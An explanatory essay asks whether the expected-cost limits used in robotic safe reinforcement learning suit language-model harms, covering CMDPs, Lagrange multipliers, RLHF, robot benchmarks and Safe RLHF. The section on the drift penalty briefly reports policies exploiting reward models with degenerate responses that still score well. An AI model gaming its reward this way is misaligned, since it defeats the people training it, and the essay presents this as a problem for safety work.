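# Whether expected-cost limits from robotic safe reinforcement learning fit language-model harms

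## Constrained reinforcement learning and how language models are fine-tuned

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and shifting its behaviour towards those that score well. Where some behaviour is dangerous, robotics researchers commonly add a second score for danger and require its average to stay under a set limit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models by training a network to score how harmful a response is and limiting the average of that score. It is uncertain whether the method works as well for language models. Limiting an average may be sensible for scrapes and collisions in a warehouse, but it may be a poor safeguard when the harm comes from a single answer given to the wrong person.

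### Policies, episodes and averages

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic vocabulary with a thermostat. At each step the thermostat reads the room temperature (the state) and turns the heater on or off (the action). It receives a reward of 1 if the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that turns readings into actions, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". More generally, a policy assigns each action a probability, so two identical readings may lead to different actions.

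An episode is one run from start to finish, here a day with 24 hourly readings. The same policy collects different total rewards on different days because the starting temperature varies, the room heats and cools in ways the thermostat does not control, and the policy itself may be partly random. Suppose it collects 20 on three days out of four and 12 on the fourth, which is cold. Its expected reward is the average of these totals, weighted by their probabilities. That is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 12 = 18, although no single day's total is 18.

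Suppose the heater sometimes overshoots, and each reading above 85°F has a cost of 1. If the three mild days have no such readings and the cold day has four, the expected cost is 1 per day.

### Putting a limit on expected cost

The standard mathematical model behind all this is the Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the reward, and the probabilities of the starting states. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.) A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, adds a cost function $c$ and a threshold $d$. The problem is then

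$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward over an episode and $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost. Both totals usually include a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which makes later steps count for less. The thermostat above satisfies an expected-cost limit of $d = 1$ and breaks one of $d = 0.5$.

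OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated robot tasks, explains the difference between reward and cost with a self-driving car. The car earns reward for getting from one place to another quickly and incurs cost for driving that breaks traffic safety standards. The formalism, called a constrained Markov decision process, goes back to a 1999 monograph by the mathematician Eitan Altman and has barely changed since. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same definition. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) describe constrained Markov decision processes as the prevalent formalism in the field.

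Altman also established that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, there is an optimal policy that does not change over time but may have to randomise. For example, suppose a fast route earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, a slow route earns 4 at no cost, and the limit on expected cost is $d = 1$. Always taking the fast route breaks the limit, so the best policy takes it on a quarter of trips and the slow route on the rest, for an expected reward of 5.5 and an expected cost of exactly 1. The optimal policy for a CMDP will incur cost, up to the limit, wherever doing so adds the most reward.

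### The multiplier

How does a learning algorithm respect the limit? The usual trick is to replace the constraint with a penalty whose size adjusts itself. Give cost an adjustable weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, and solve

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \max_\pi \; \big[\, J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_c(\pi) - d) \,\big].$$

For any fixed $\lambda$, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the modified reward $r - \lambda c$. This works because the limit is on an average, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) points out that the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values, so long as reward and cost share a discount factor. An algorithm that can maximise expected reward can therefore maximise the penalised version without modification, which is a large part of why the expected-cost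 limit is so popular.

Training then alternates between two moves. The policy takes a step towards higher penalised reward, and the multiplier takes a step of its own:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. In practice $J_c$ must be estimated. *Improving Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method* (2021) uses this form of the update and estimates $J_c$ from the costs of previous episodes.

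Suppose $\lambda = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $d = 1$, and recent episodes cost 3 on average. This exceeds the limit by 2, so $\lambda$ rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. Before the update, a risky action with a reward of 2 and a cost of 3 had a penalised reward of 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5, which was better than doing nothing. Its penalised reward is now 2 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.1, so the next policy step discourages it. If average cost then drops to 0.4, $\lambda$ falls to 0.64.

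Kushwaha and colleagues interpret $\lambda$ as a penalty for breaking the constraint. A designer could fix the penalty by hand, but would then have to guess which value produces an acceptable level of cost. With the multiplier, the designer specifies the acceptable level and the algorithm adjusts the penalty accordingly.

The proof that this procedure finds the best permitted policy requires conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. The multiplier also reacts to violations after they happen, so the policy can exceed the limit during training even if it ends up within it. According to the documentation of *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, too large a step size makes the multiplier oscillate, while too small a step size slows convergence. A high starting value makes early exploration safer but can interfere with the task.

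### Fine-tuning from human feedback

A language model fresh from pretraining continues text, so if asked for the capital of France, it may well carry on with a list of similar questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through further stages of training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it on preferences about responses. The early recipe, which OpenAI used for its InstructGPT model in 2022, had three steps. By Lambert's rough figures, the model first learned to imitate about 10,000 examples of good answers, then people compared responses to 33,000 prompts, and finally the model underwent reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Current recipes have many more stages, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but they still include preference training.

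The robotics vocabulary carries over with some changes. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The prompt is the state, and the whole response is the action. In the standard setup, an episode consists of one prompt and one response, which receives a single score, so there is no discounting. Expected reward is therefore an average over both the prompts in the training collection and the responses the model might give to each. The developer determines the prompt distribution by assembling that collection.

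The other big change is where the score comes from. A thermostat's reward is a line of code. Nobody can write the corresponding line for "a helpful answer", so developers show annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then need a way to turn a pile of such verdicts into a number for each response. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every response has a hidden score and that the probability of an annotator preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

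$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, annotators are equally likely to prefer either. If the first scores 1 point higher, they prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores 3 points higher, about 95%. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so scores of 102 and 101 predict the same preferences as scores of 2 and 1. Comparisons alone therefore don't fix a zero point, which doesn't matter for maximising a score but makes it harder to set a threshold that the score must stay below.

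The reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers typically take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to maximize the probability of the annotators' choices. For each comparison, the training loss is $-\log \sigma(s_w - s_l)$, where $s_w$ is the winner's score and $s_l$ is the loser's. The loss is about 0.31 if the network scores the winner 1 point above the loser, and about 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below. A cost model, as in Safe RLHF, comes from the same kind of training, but the annotators judge which response is more harmful.

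### The penalty for drift

A reward model imitates human judgement only in the region that its training data covers. A policy trained hard enough against it will find bad responses that score well. Lambert's examples are repeated text, sudden switches of language and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but reaches wildly wrong answers. Lambert also describes a 2022 experiment that measured this gap. Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and tracked the policy's score on the other. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second.

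The common remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage. The charge is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

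If the reference model gives a response a probability of 1% and the trained policy gives it 20%, the bracketed term is log 20, or about 3, whenever the policy produces that response. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.1, this reduces the reward by 0.3. The largest penalties are for responses to which the reference model assigns almost no probability. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026.

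All the pieces now fit into one problem: maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, subject to expected cost of at most $d$. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, work out what the best policy looks like for a given multiplier:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

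The formula tilts the reference model's probabilities towards responses with high penalised reward. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model. One is harmful (reward 2, cost 1) and the other is safe (reward 1, cost 0). With no multiplier, the tilted policy gives the harmful response 73% of the time. This falls to 50% at $\lambda = 1$ and 27% at $\lambda = 2$. To meet a limit of $d = 0.2$, the multiplier has to reach about 2.4, where the harmful response appears 20% of the time and the expected cost equals the limit.

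Chittepu and colleagues prove in general that, in the idealised problem, average cost never increases as $\lambda$ increases. The exponential factor is never zero, so at any finite multiplier the tilted policy can still produce any response that the reference model could, only less often.

### Four kinds of limit

An average is only one of the things a designer might limit. Write $C$ for the total cost of an episode, which in single-response fine-tuning is the cost of one response. The main options are these:

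- A limit on the average, the expected-cost limit: $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$.
- A limit on the frequency of harm: $\Pr(\text{harm}) \le \delta$, for some tolerated probability $\delta$.
- A limit on the worst fraction: $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$, where CVaR at level $\alpha$ (conditional value at risk) is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes.
- A limit on every case: $\Pr(C \le d) = 1$, which *Saute RL* (2022) and other robotics papers call "almost sure" safety and which for a language model becomes a per-response limit.

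Some papers write the CVaR level as $1-\alpha$ where it is written $\alpha$ here, so their "95%" is the worst 5% here. Wachi and colleagues also distinguish limits on each step from limits on the whole episode, but the two are the same when an episode is a single response.

Each option gives a different number for the same behaviour. For example, if 90 of 100 equally likely responses have a cost of 0, nine have a cost of 1 and one has a cost of 11, the average cost is 0.2. If any positive cost counts as harm, the frequency of harm is 10%. The worst 5% of responses have an average cost of 3, and the highest cost is 11.

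## The average-cost limit in robot learning

Researchers in robot learning mostly limit the average cost. The practice comes from telecommunications, where customers often want a guaranteed average, and it suited the simulated tasks on which researchers later tested robots. Some roboticists now argue that limiting the average allows too much unsafe behavior.

### From networks to robots

Altman wrote the 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes with queues and networks in mind. In its typical problem, a controller has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and one chapter works through a single-server queue. In *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, Altman explains that such problems had become pressing because telephone, data and television networks were merging, and each kind of traffic tolerated different amounts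 of delay and loss. Networks built on Asynchronous Transfer Mode, a standard of the time, could guarantee users bounds on delay and loss if they kept their own traffic within agreed limits. An expected-cost limit suits such a guarantee because a network carries enormous numbers of packets, losing one does little harm, and callers notice the share that go missing.

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) applied the framework to simulated robots controlled by neural networks. Their motivating example is an industrial arm learning to assemble a new product. While experimenting, the arm might damage itself or the factory, or hurt people nearby. They therefore wanted every policy during training to stay within the limit, not only the final one, which the multiplier method doesn't guarantee.

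Their algorithm, CPO, works in small steps. It runs the current policy, uses the results to predict the reward and cost of slightly different policies, and moves to the one with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. If no nearby policy qualifies, it takes a step that only reduces cost. The predictions get worse further from the current policy, so CPO caps the KL divergence of each step at a small number $\delta$. Achiam and colleagues prove that the next policy's expected cost then satisfies

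$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$, so an $\epsilon$ of only 0.1 would allow the policy to exceed its limit by 140. The guarantee is very loose, and the case for CPO rests mostly on its experiments.

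In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost of 1 whenever it was outside a narrower safe zone. The multiplier method roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. CPO quickly brought the cost close to the limit and kept it there. With fixed penalties, the results depended heavily on the weight the designer guessed. A weight of 1 on cost produced a robot that incurred very high costs, and a weight of 5 produced one that never earned any reward.

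Two years later, OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, which Achiam helped to create, gave researchers shared tasks with three robots. Peking University's *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) rebuilt it and added robots, tasks and a library of 16 algorithms. Several of its developers also worked on Safe RLHF, which applied to language models the expected-cost limit they had been testing on simulated robots. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a faster benchmark of the same kind, still describe a bound on expected cumulative cost as the most widely adopted approach in the field.

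### A budget of 25

In a typical task, PointGoal1, a simple robot has to reach a target on a flat floor. Each time the robot arrives, the target moves to a new random place. The floor is scattered with hazards, areas that the robot can enter but shouldn't. The robot incurs a cost of 1 for every time step it spends in one. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and the usual cost limit is 25, so on average the robot may spend 2.5% of its time in hazards.

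The cost counts each step spent in a hazard rather than each entry, so crossing one hazard for ten steps adds as much cost as touching ten hazards for one step each. Cost is never negative, so a perfect episode scores 0 and can offset at most 25 of excess cost elsewhere. Because the limit of 25 applies to the average, nine perfect episodes allow a tenth with a cost of 250.

*Safety-Gymnasium* compares algorithms that have a cost limit with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that ignores cost. On PointGoal1, PPO incurred a cost of about 48 per episode, 1.93 times the limit of 25. A related algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), incurred 0.91 times the limit when given a multiplier, and earned 72% of PPO's reward. PPO with a multiplier still incurred 1.5 times the limit and earned only 47% of the reward it earned without one.

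On other tasks, meeting the limit means losing much more reward. When a car-like robot had to press buttons, PPO's cost was 16 times the limit. Adding a multiplier brought the cost to less than half the limit, but the robot more or less stopped doing the task and earned 1% of PPO's reward. On tasks where a robot incurs cost for running too fast, the multiplier cut PPO's cost by 98% and its reward by only 45%.

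Limiting the average cost is sensible in these tasks. The violations are small, numerous and roughly interchangeable. A policy exactly at its budget commits about 2,500 of them in 100 episodes, which is plenty for estimating the rate. The simulator records the robot's position, so the cost is measured directly and nobody has to judge whether a violation occurred. Each episode has a new random layout, and nobody studies the policy to find the layout it handles worst. Its average cost in testing is therefore a good guide to its average cost later, as long as the later layouts come from the same random process.

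Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), who criticize average-cost limits in *SB-TRPO*, accept that they suit wear and tear and the use of resources, such as the charge of a robot that has to finish its mission before its battery runs out. The total matters in these cases, and small savings in one place offset small excesses in another.

A cost budget also helps with the problem CPO was designed to solve, which is safety during training. A robot that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, and if it starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, nobody can reasonably demand that it never enter a hazard. A budget at least limits the damage while it learns. *Safety Gym* therefore proposed tracking the average cost over all of training as well as the cost of the finished policy.

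Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, think this measure is too crude. They compare two paths near a forbidden zone with similar total costs. On one, the robot spends eight steps in a row inside the zone, while on the other it never spends more than three. They consider the long stay more harmful and less informative, since a robot learns more about where the boundary is from brief crossings. Because total cost doesn't capture this difference, they propose reporting the longest unbroken run of violations as a share of the episode. Whether a long stay is worse depends on the hazard. It would be worse on a hot surface, but perhaps not on wet paint.

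### The worst tenth of episodes

Eckel and colleagues object to adding up costs within an episode. Averaging across episodes is a more serious worry, because a low average cost can include a few terrible episodes. To measure how bad those few are, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, ran each trained policy for 100 new episodes, and averaged the cost of the ten worst. This average is the CVaR at level 0.1. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR is also within the budget of 25.

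None of the policies was. Across the three tasks, the worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The results on PointGoal1, the only task on which they report all five algorithms, were as follows:

| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO with a multiplier | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| Soft actor-critic (SAC) with a multiplier | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
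| FOCOPS, a method related to CPO | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

CPO's average cost was 19, well within the limit, so it would have passed the usual benchmark, but the average cost in its worst tenth of episodes was 139.

Only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task in this comparison, CPO on PointGoal1, met the average limit. The title's "safe on average" does not fit the other eight, which had average costs of 47 to 87. In those eight, the algorithms failed to enforce the limit, which is a different problem from the limit being the wrong one.

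CPO also barely did the task, earning about a ninth of the best policies' reward. In *Safety-Gymnasium*'s own runs on PointGoal1, CPO kept 78% of PPO's reward with a cost 1.1 times the budget, so the low reward is not inherent to the algorithm. Tetteh and Fleming found two more policies of the same kind on a box-pushing task. The policies' average costs were 8 and 20, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 76 and 204, and rewards were close to zero. These results show that an average cost within the limit can hide very bad episodes, but every navigation example comes from a robot that had largely stopped doing its task.

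Would a stricter limit have helped? They tried four kinds on the navigation tasks with many hazards:

- Some runs trained a network to predict whether the robot could still avoid violations. The robot pursued reward where it could, and only safety where it couldn't.
- Others showed the robot how much of its budget remained and replaced its reward with a penalty once the budget ran out.
- A third group kept the multiplier but adjusted it according to the worst recent episodes, or according to how widely their costs varied.
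- The rest predicted a range of possible future costs for each action and penalised the upper end of that range.

This came to 38 training runs. None of the policies given the full 100-episode test on PointGoal1 was tail-safe. As the penalties grew, reward fell towards zero, but the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130 and often rose. They suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so that a penalty can't discourage the violations without also discouraging the task. Each configuration was trained only once, so the individual numbers are unreliable, but all four approaches failed in the same way.

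The results were very different for robots that had to run within a speed limit. A method Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work was tail-safe in every training run on three of four such tasks, and in four of five runs on the other. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, it earned a reward of 2,868 and had no violations in the worst tenth of episodes.

An average-cost limit with a safety margin can sometimes control the worst cases too, but at lower reward. On HalfCheetah, SAC with an ordinary multiplier averaged a cost of 308 under the standard budget of 25. In a single run with an internal budget of 10, the worst tenth of outcomes stayed within 25, but the reward was only 1,693.

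They explain the contrast by the safe episodes, which have to be both frequent and rewarding. The HalfCheetah policy stayed within budget in all 200 plotted episodes, with a typical reward above 2,900. On a button-pressing task, the same method found some safe episodes with high reward, but only 7% of episodes were safe. On a harder version of the goal task, safe episodes had almost no reward. If the only way to be safe is to do nothing useful or to get lucky with the layout, there is no good behaviour for a heavier penalty to push the policy towards.

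They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the robot earned about the same reward, but the average cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 41, 82 and 177. With sixteen hazards, that average rose to 397 and reward collapsed. Two hazards broke the trend, with a worst-tenth average of 116, higher than with four, even though 94% of episodes were within budget. Each setting had one training run, and no setting was tail-safe. Every success was also on a speed-limit task and every failure on a navigation task, so some other difference between the two could be responsible. One possibility is that a running robot can slow down almost anywhere, while a navigating robot has to deal with whatever layout it gets.

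### Stricter limits in robotics

The benchmarks reflect only one of several ideas about safety in robotics. Other researchers limit the expected cost from each starting state or the cost of each run, and industry limits the force of each contact.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, object to averaging over starting states. An expected-cost limit allows a robot to be unsafe from some starting states if it is safe enough from others, and meeting the limit doesn't show which are which. But safety from every starting state is often impossible. In their example of emergency braking, a car that can slow by at most 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so no policy can prevent a crash if the obstacle is 30 metres away.

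They therefore require the expected cost to be within the limit separately for every starting state from which some policy could achieve this. One multiplier can't enforce so many limits, so they train a second network that outputs a multiplier for each state. Where the policy's expected cost is well below the limit, the multiplier should fall to zero. Where the limit is only just met, it settles at some positive value. Where no policy can meet the limit, it keeps growing. A very large multiplier thus identifies these states, and the policy acts as safely as it can in them.

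Ma and colleagues report fewer violations and higher average reward than earlier methods. The reward gain must come from better training. If every start can be made safe, any policy that meets the limit from each start also meets it on average, so the best policy under their limit can't earn more average reward than the best policy under the average limit. Their limit still averages cost over everything that might happen from a given starting state, so a policy could meet it while doing very badly one time in a hundred from the same start.

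A designer has to limit the cost of each run to remove that average as well. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) justify such a limit in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* with the example of Mars rovers. A single violation can end the mission, and NASA's engineers want safety with high probability, so a limit that holds "on average" is no use to them.

*Sauté RL* (2022) aims for this kind of limit by including the remaining budget in what the robot observes. This value starts at 1 and falls at every step by $c/d$, the step's cost divided by the total budget. With a budget of 25, five steps in a hazard at a cost of 1 each bring it down to 0.8. Once it drops below zero, a penalty replaces the reward for the rest of the episode. The robot can therefore learn to take a short cut when it has enough budget left and a detour when it doesn't. A policy that can't observe its past costs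 can't do this. The penalty discourages the robot from exceeding the budget but doesn't prevent it. This is the budget-tracking method that Tetteh and Fleming tried on navigation, in four versions, without success.

Wachi and colleagues go further and restrict the actions themselves. At each step, their algorithm estimates the cost of every action with a margin of error, and the robot may choose only actions whose cost, even at the top of that margin, is within the amount still allowed. If no action qualifies, the robot makes an emergency stop, the policy receives a penalty, and the episode restarts from a safe position. In their experiments on small grid worlds and *Safety Gym* tasks, the robot never violated a constraint, even during training. The method requires that the robot can stop safely at any moment and that the cost is regular enough to estimate before acting.

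Wagner and colleagues reject positive budgets when any violation would be a catastrophe, because they think no amount of catastrophic failure can meaningfully be called "acceptable". They regard a number like 25 as a tuning parameter that doesn't belong in the definition of the problem. When they gave existing algorithms a budget of 15 instead of 0, the algorithms used it. On the easier tasks, the algorithms became much less safe for little extra reward.

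Their own limit is an expected cost of zero. Since costs are never negative, the average can be zero only if practically every episode has zero cost, so here the average limit and the limit on every episode are the same. If costs could be negative, the two limits would differ, because a negative cost in one episode could cancel a positive cost in another.

Ordinary algorithms work poorly with a cost limit of zero. The average cost can never be below the limit, so the multiplier can never fall. CPO has a related problem, since it keeps taking steps that only reduce cost and may never return to improving reward. Wagner and colleagues instead require each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available, 75% in their main experiments, which leaves room to improve reward in the same update.

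On a hard version of the goal task, their policy completed 68% of episodes without any violation, with an average reward of 2.4. CPO, also with a budget of zero, completed 86% without a violation, but its average reward was −1.5. Across their seven tasks, the share of violation-free episodes ranged from 66% to 100%. An algorithm with a budget of zero can therefore still violate the limit in about a third of episodes. They recommend adding separate safeguards once a robot is in use.

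ISO/TS 15066, an industry technical specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, covers the kind of factory arm that Achiam and colleagues had in mind. It gives maximum forces and pressures for contact with different parts of the body. These limits apply to each contact, so an arm that hits a worker too hard has exceeded them even if its previous thousand contacts were gentle.

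## How Safe RLHF applied the limit to language models

Dai and colleagues first required every response to be safe, a rule as strict as the one for factory arms. They then relaxed it to a limit on average cost because they considered the strict rule hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. Much of the later work on constrained fine-tuning starts from the relaxed version.

### Separate labels for help and harm

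In ordinary RLHF, annotators give one overall verdict on each pair of responses, so they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves. Dai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses, and the other gives well-organised advice, which does more of what the user asked but is also more harmful.

Safe RLHF collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Seventy crowdworkers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, financial crime, self-harm and child abuse, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then compared responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the two judgements raised agreement between workers from 62% for a single overall verdict to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety.

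Safe RLHF trains a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and the safe and unsafe labels. The cost model should score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below. The labels set this zero point, which comparisons alone can't do.

### From every response to the average

With the two models in hand, Dai and colleagues write down what they want:

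$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y.$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $D$ is the prompt distribution, $R$ is the reward model's score and $C$ is the cost model's score. The reward is an average, but the cost limit applies to each response.

In the next step they give it up. Guaranteeing safety for all potential responses, they write, is "not straightforward using RL methods", so they put the cost into the same form as the reward:

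$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le d.$$

(They write the threshold as $-d$. It is $d$ here, as in the earlier formulas.)

Safe RLHF points to a real difficulty with the strict rule, which sets a separate requirement for each of an enormous number of possible responses, while training samples only a few of them. A language model also gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so no ordinary model can satisfy the strict rule literally. The average cost is a single number, so training can estimate it from a batch of samples and enforce a limit on it with one multiplier.

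It is less clear how closely a model that meets the relaxed rule also follows the original one. Dai and colleagues call the new problem a surrogate and say that the threshold $d$ is meant to control the probability of harmful responses. Lowering $d$ pushes scores down, which will usually make harmful responses rarer. But because safe responses have negative scores, no value of $d$ corresponds to a particular probability of harm.

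There were options between the strict version and a limit on expected cost. Dai and colleagues credit the strict version to a 2017 paper by Chow and colleagues, which is mostly about limits on the tail of the cost distribution, such as CVaR. Dai and colleagues did not use tail limits in Safe RLHF, although the 2024 conference version of their paper lists *Sauté RL*, the robotics method that tracks a remaining budget, among the techniques they were considering for later work.

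### How the multiplier moves

Training alternates between the policy and the multiplier, as in robotics. To decide whether the limit is met, Dai and colleagues keep a moving average $\bar{C}$ of the cost model's recent scores. They then update the logarithm of the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar{C} - d).$$

The step size $\alpha$ was 0.01 in the first round of training. Suppose the threshold is 0 and recent responses have an average cost of 2. One update then raises a multiplier of 1 to 1.02 and a multiplier of 5 to 5.53. Updating the logarithm keeps the multiplier above zero, but it also makes the multiplier change quickly when it is large and slowly when it is small. If the average cost stayed at 2, the multiplier would take about 40 updates to climb from 1 to 5 and about 450 to climb from 0.1 to 1. A multiplier that had shrunk while responses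 were safe would therefore rise slowly if harmful responses came back.

The policy learns from a weighted average of the two scores,

$$\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{1+\lambda},$$

minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. At $\lambda = 1$ reward and cost count equally, and at $\lambda = 4$ cost has 80% of the weight. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ stops the combined score from growing with the multiplier, so the drift penalty keeps roughly the same influence throughout. The policy also keeps practising on ordinary instruction-following examples, so that it doesn't lose its general abilities.

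### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and trained it in three rounds, producing Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round they assembled prompts, collected responses from the current model, had those responses labelled, trained new reward and cost models, and ran the constrained training. From the second round on, they added prompts that their own researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

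| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Prompts unrelated to safety | 1,448 | 1,480 | 1,501 |
| Safety prompts already solved | 379 | 1,449 | 2,471 |
| Safety prompts not yet solved | 3,491 | 1,500 | 942 |
| Prompts written to provoke harm | 0 | 464 | 636 |

A threshold of −3 is a safety margin, since responses must on average score 3 points better than the borderline. However, the average is over the prompts in the table, and the share of those that were unrelated to safety or already solved rose from 34% in the first round to 60% in the second and 72% in the third. The cost model also changed between rounds. A threshold of −3 was therefore a different standard in round three than in round two, and may have been easier to meet, whereas a robot's budget of 25 steps in hazards means the same thing in every training run.

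The results were good for 2023. Crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Dai and colleagues also had people and GPT-4 compare the models' responses in pairs, and converted the outcomes into Elo scores. Based on the human judgements, Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B in helpfulness and 238 higher in harmlessness. Based on GPT-4's, the gains were 245 and 268. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 238 points means winning about 80% of comparisons.

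The evaluation prompts included questions written for each of the 14 harm categories and a tenth of the provocative prompts from each round. The 2.45% is therefore the rate of harmful answers to deliberately difficult prompts, not an estimate of how often ordinary users would see one. The fall from 53% also cannot be attributed to the expected-cost limit alone, because each round introduced new prompts, new labels and new scoring models, and Alpaca-7B had started with little safety training.

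### Did the adjustable multiplier help?

Two comparisons come closer to isolating the method's effect. In one, Dai and colleagues had workers give a single overall preference for the first round's responses, then ran ordinary RLHF on those preferences. Helpfulness rose notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This shows that Safe RLHF's labels and limit help when used together, but not how much each contributes, because the comparison changed both.

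The other comparison kept the two scoring models but replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight $\nu$, so the policy maximised $R - \nu C$. Of the seven weights tested, the two smallest (0.01 and 0.5) and the three largest (5, 10 and 100) over-optimised one quality to the detriment of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but the improvements were still smaller than Safe RLHF's in GPT-4 evaluations.

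This result is a little puzzling, because in theory an adjustable multiplier has no advantage over the right fixed one. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, show that in the idealised problem the best policy under an expected-cost limit is also the best policy for some fixed multiplier. If Safe RLHF beat all seven fixed weights, then either none of them was close enough to the right value, or changing the weight during training helps. The second explanation is plausible, because a heavy penalty may help while half of all responses are harmful but hinder training once few are.

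Dai and colleagues give several reasons for their approach, including that the multiplier adjusts the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness without hand-tuning. That advantage would remain even if fixed weights could match the multiplier's results.

They also want to avoid over-optimising for harmlessness, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. A fixed penalty always rewards making a safe response even safer. Under a limit, the multiplier shrinks once the average cost is low enough, and training turns back to helpfulness. Dai and colleagues say this happened in the third round, when the model was already safe enough and training mostly maintained its harmlessness.

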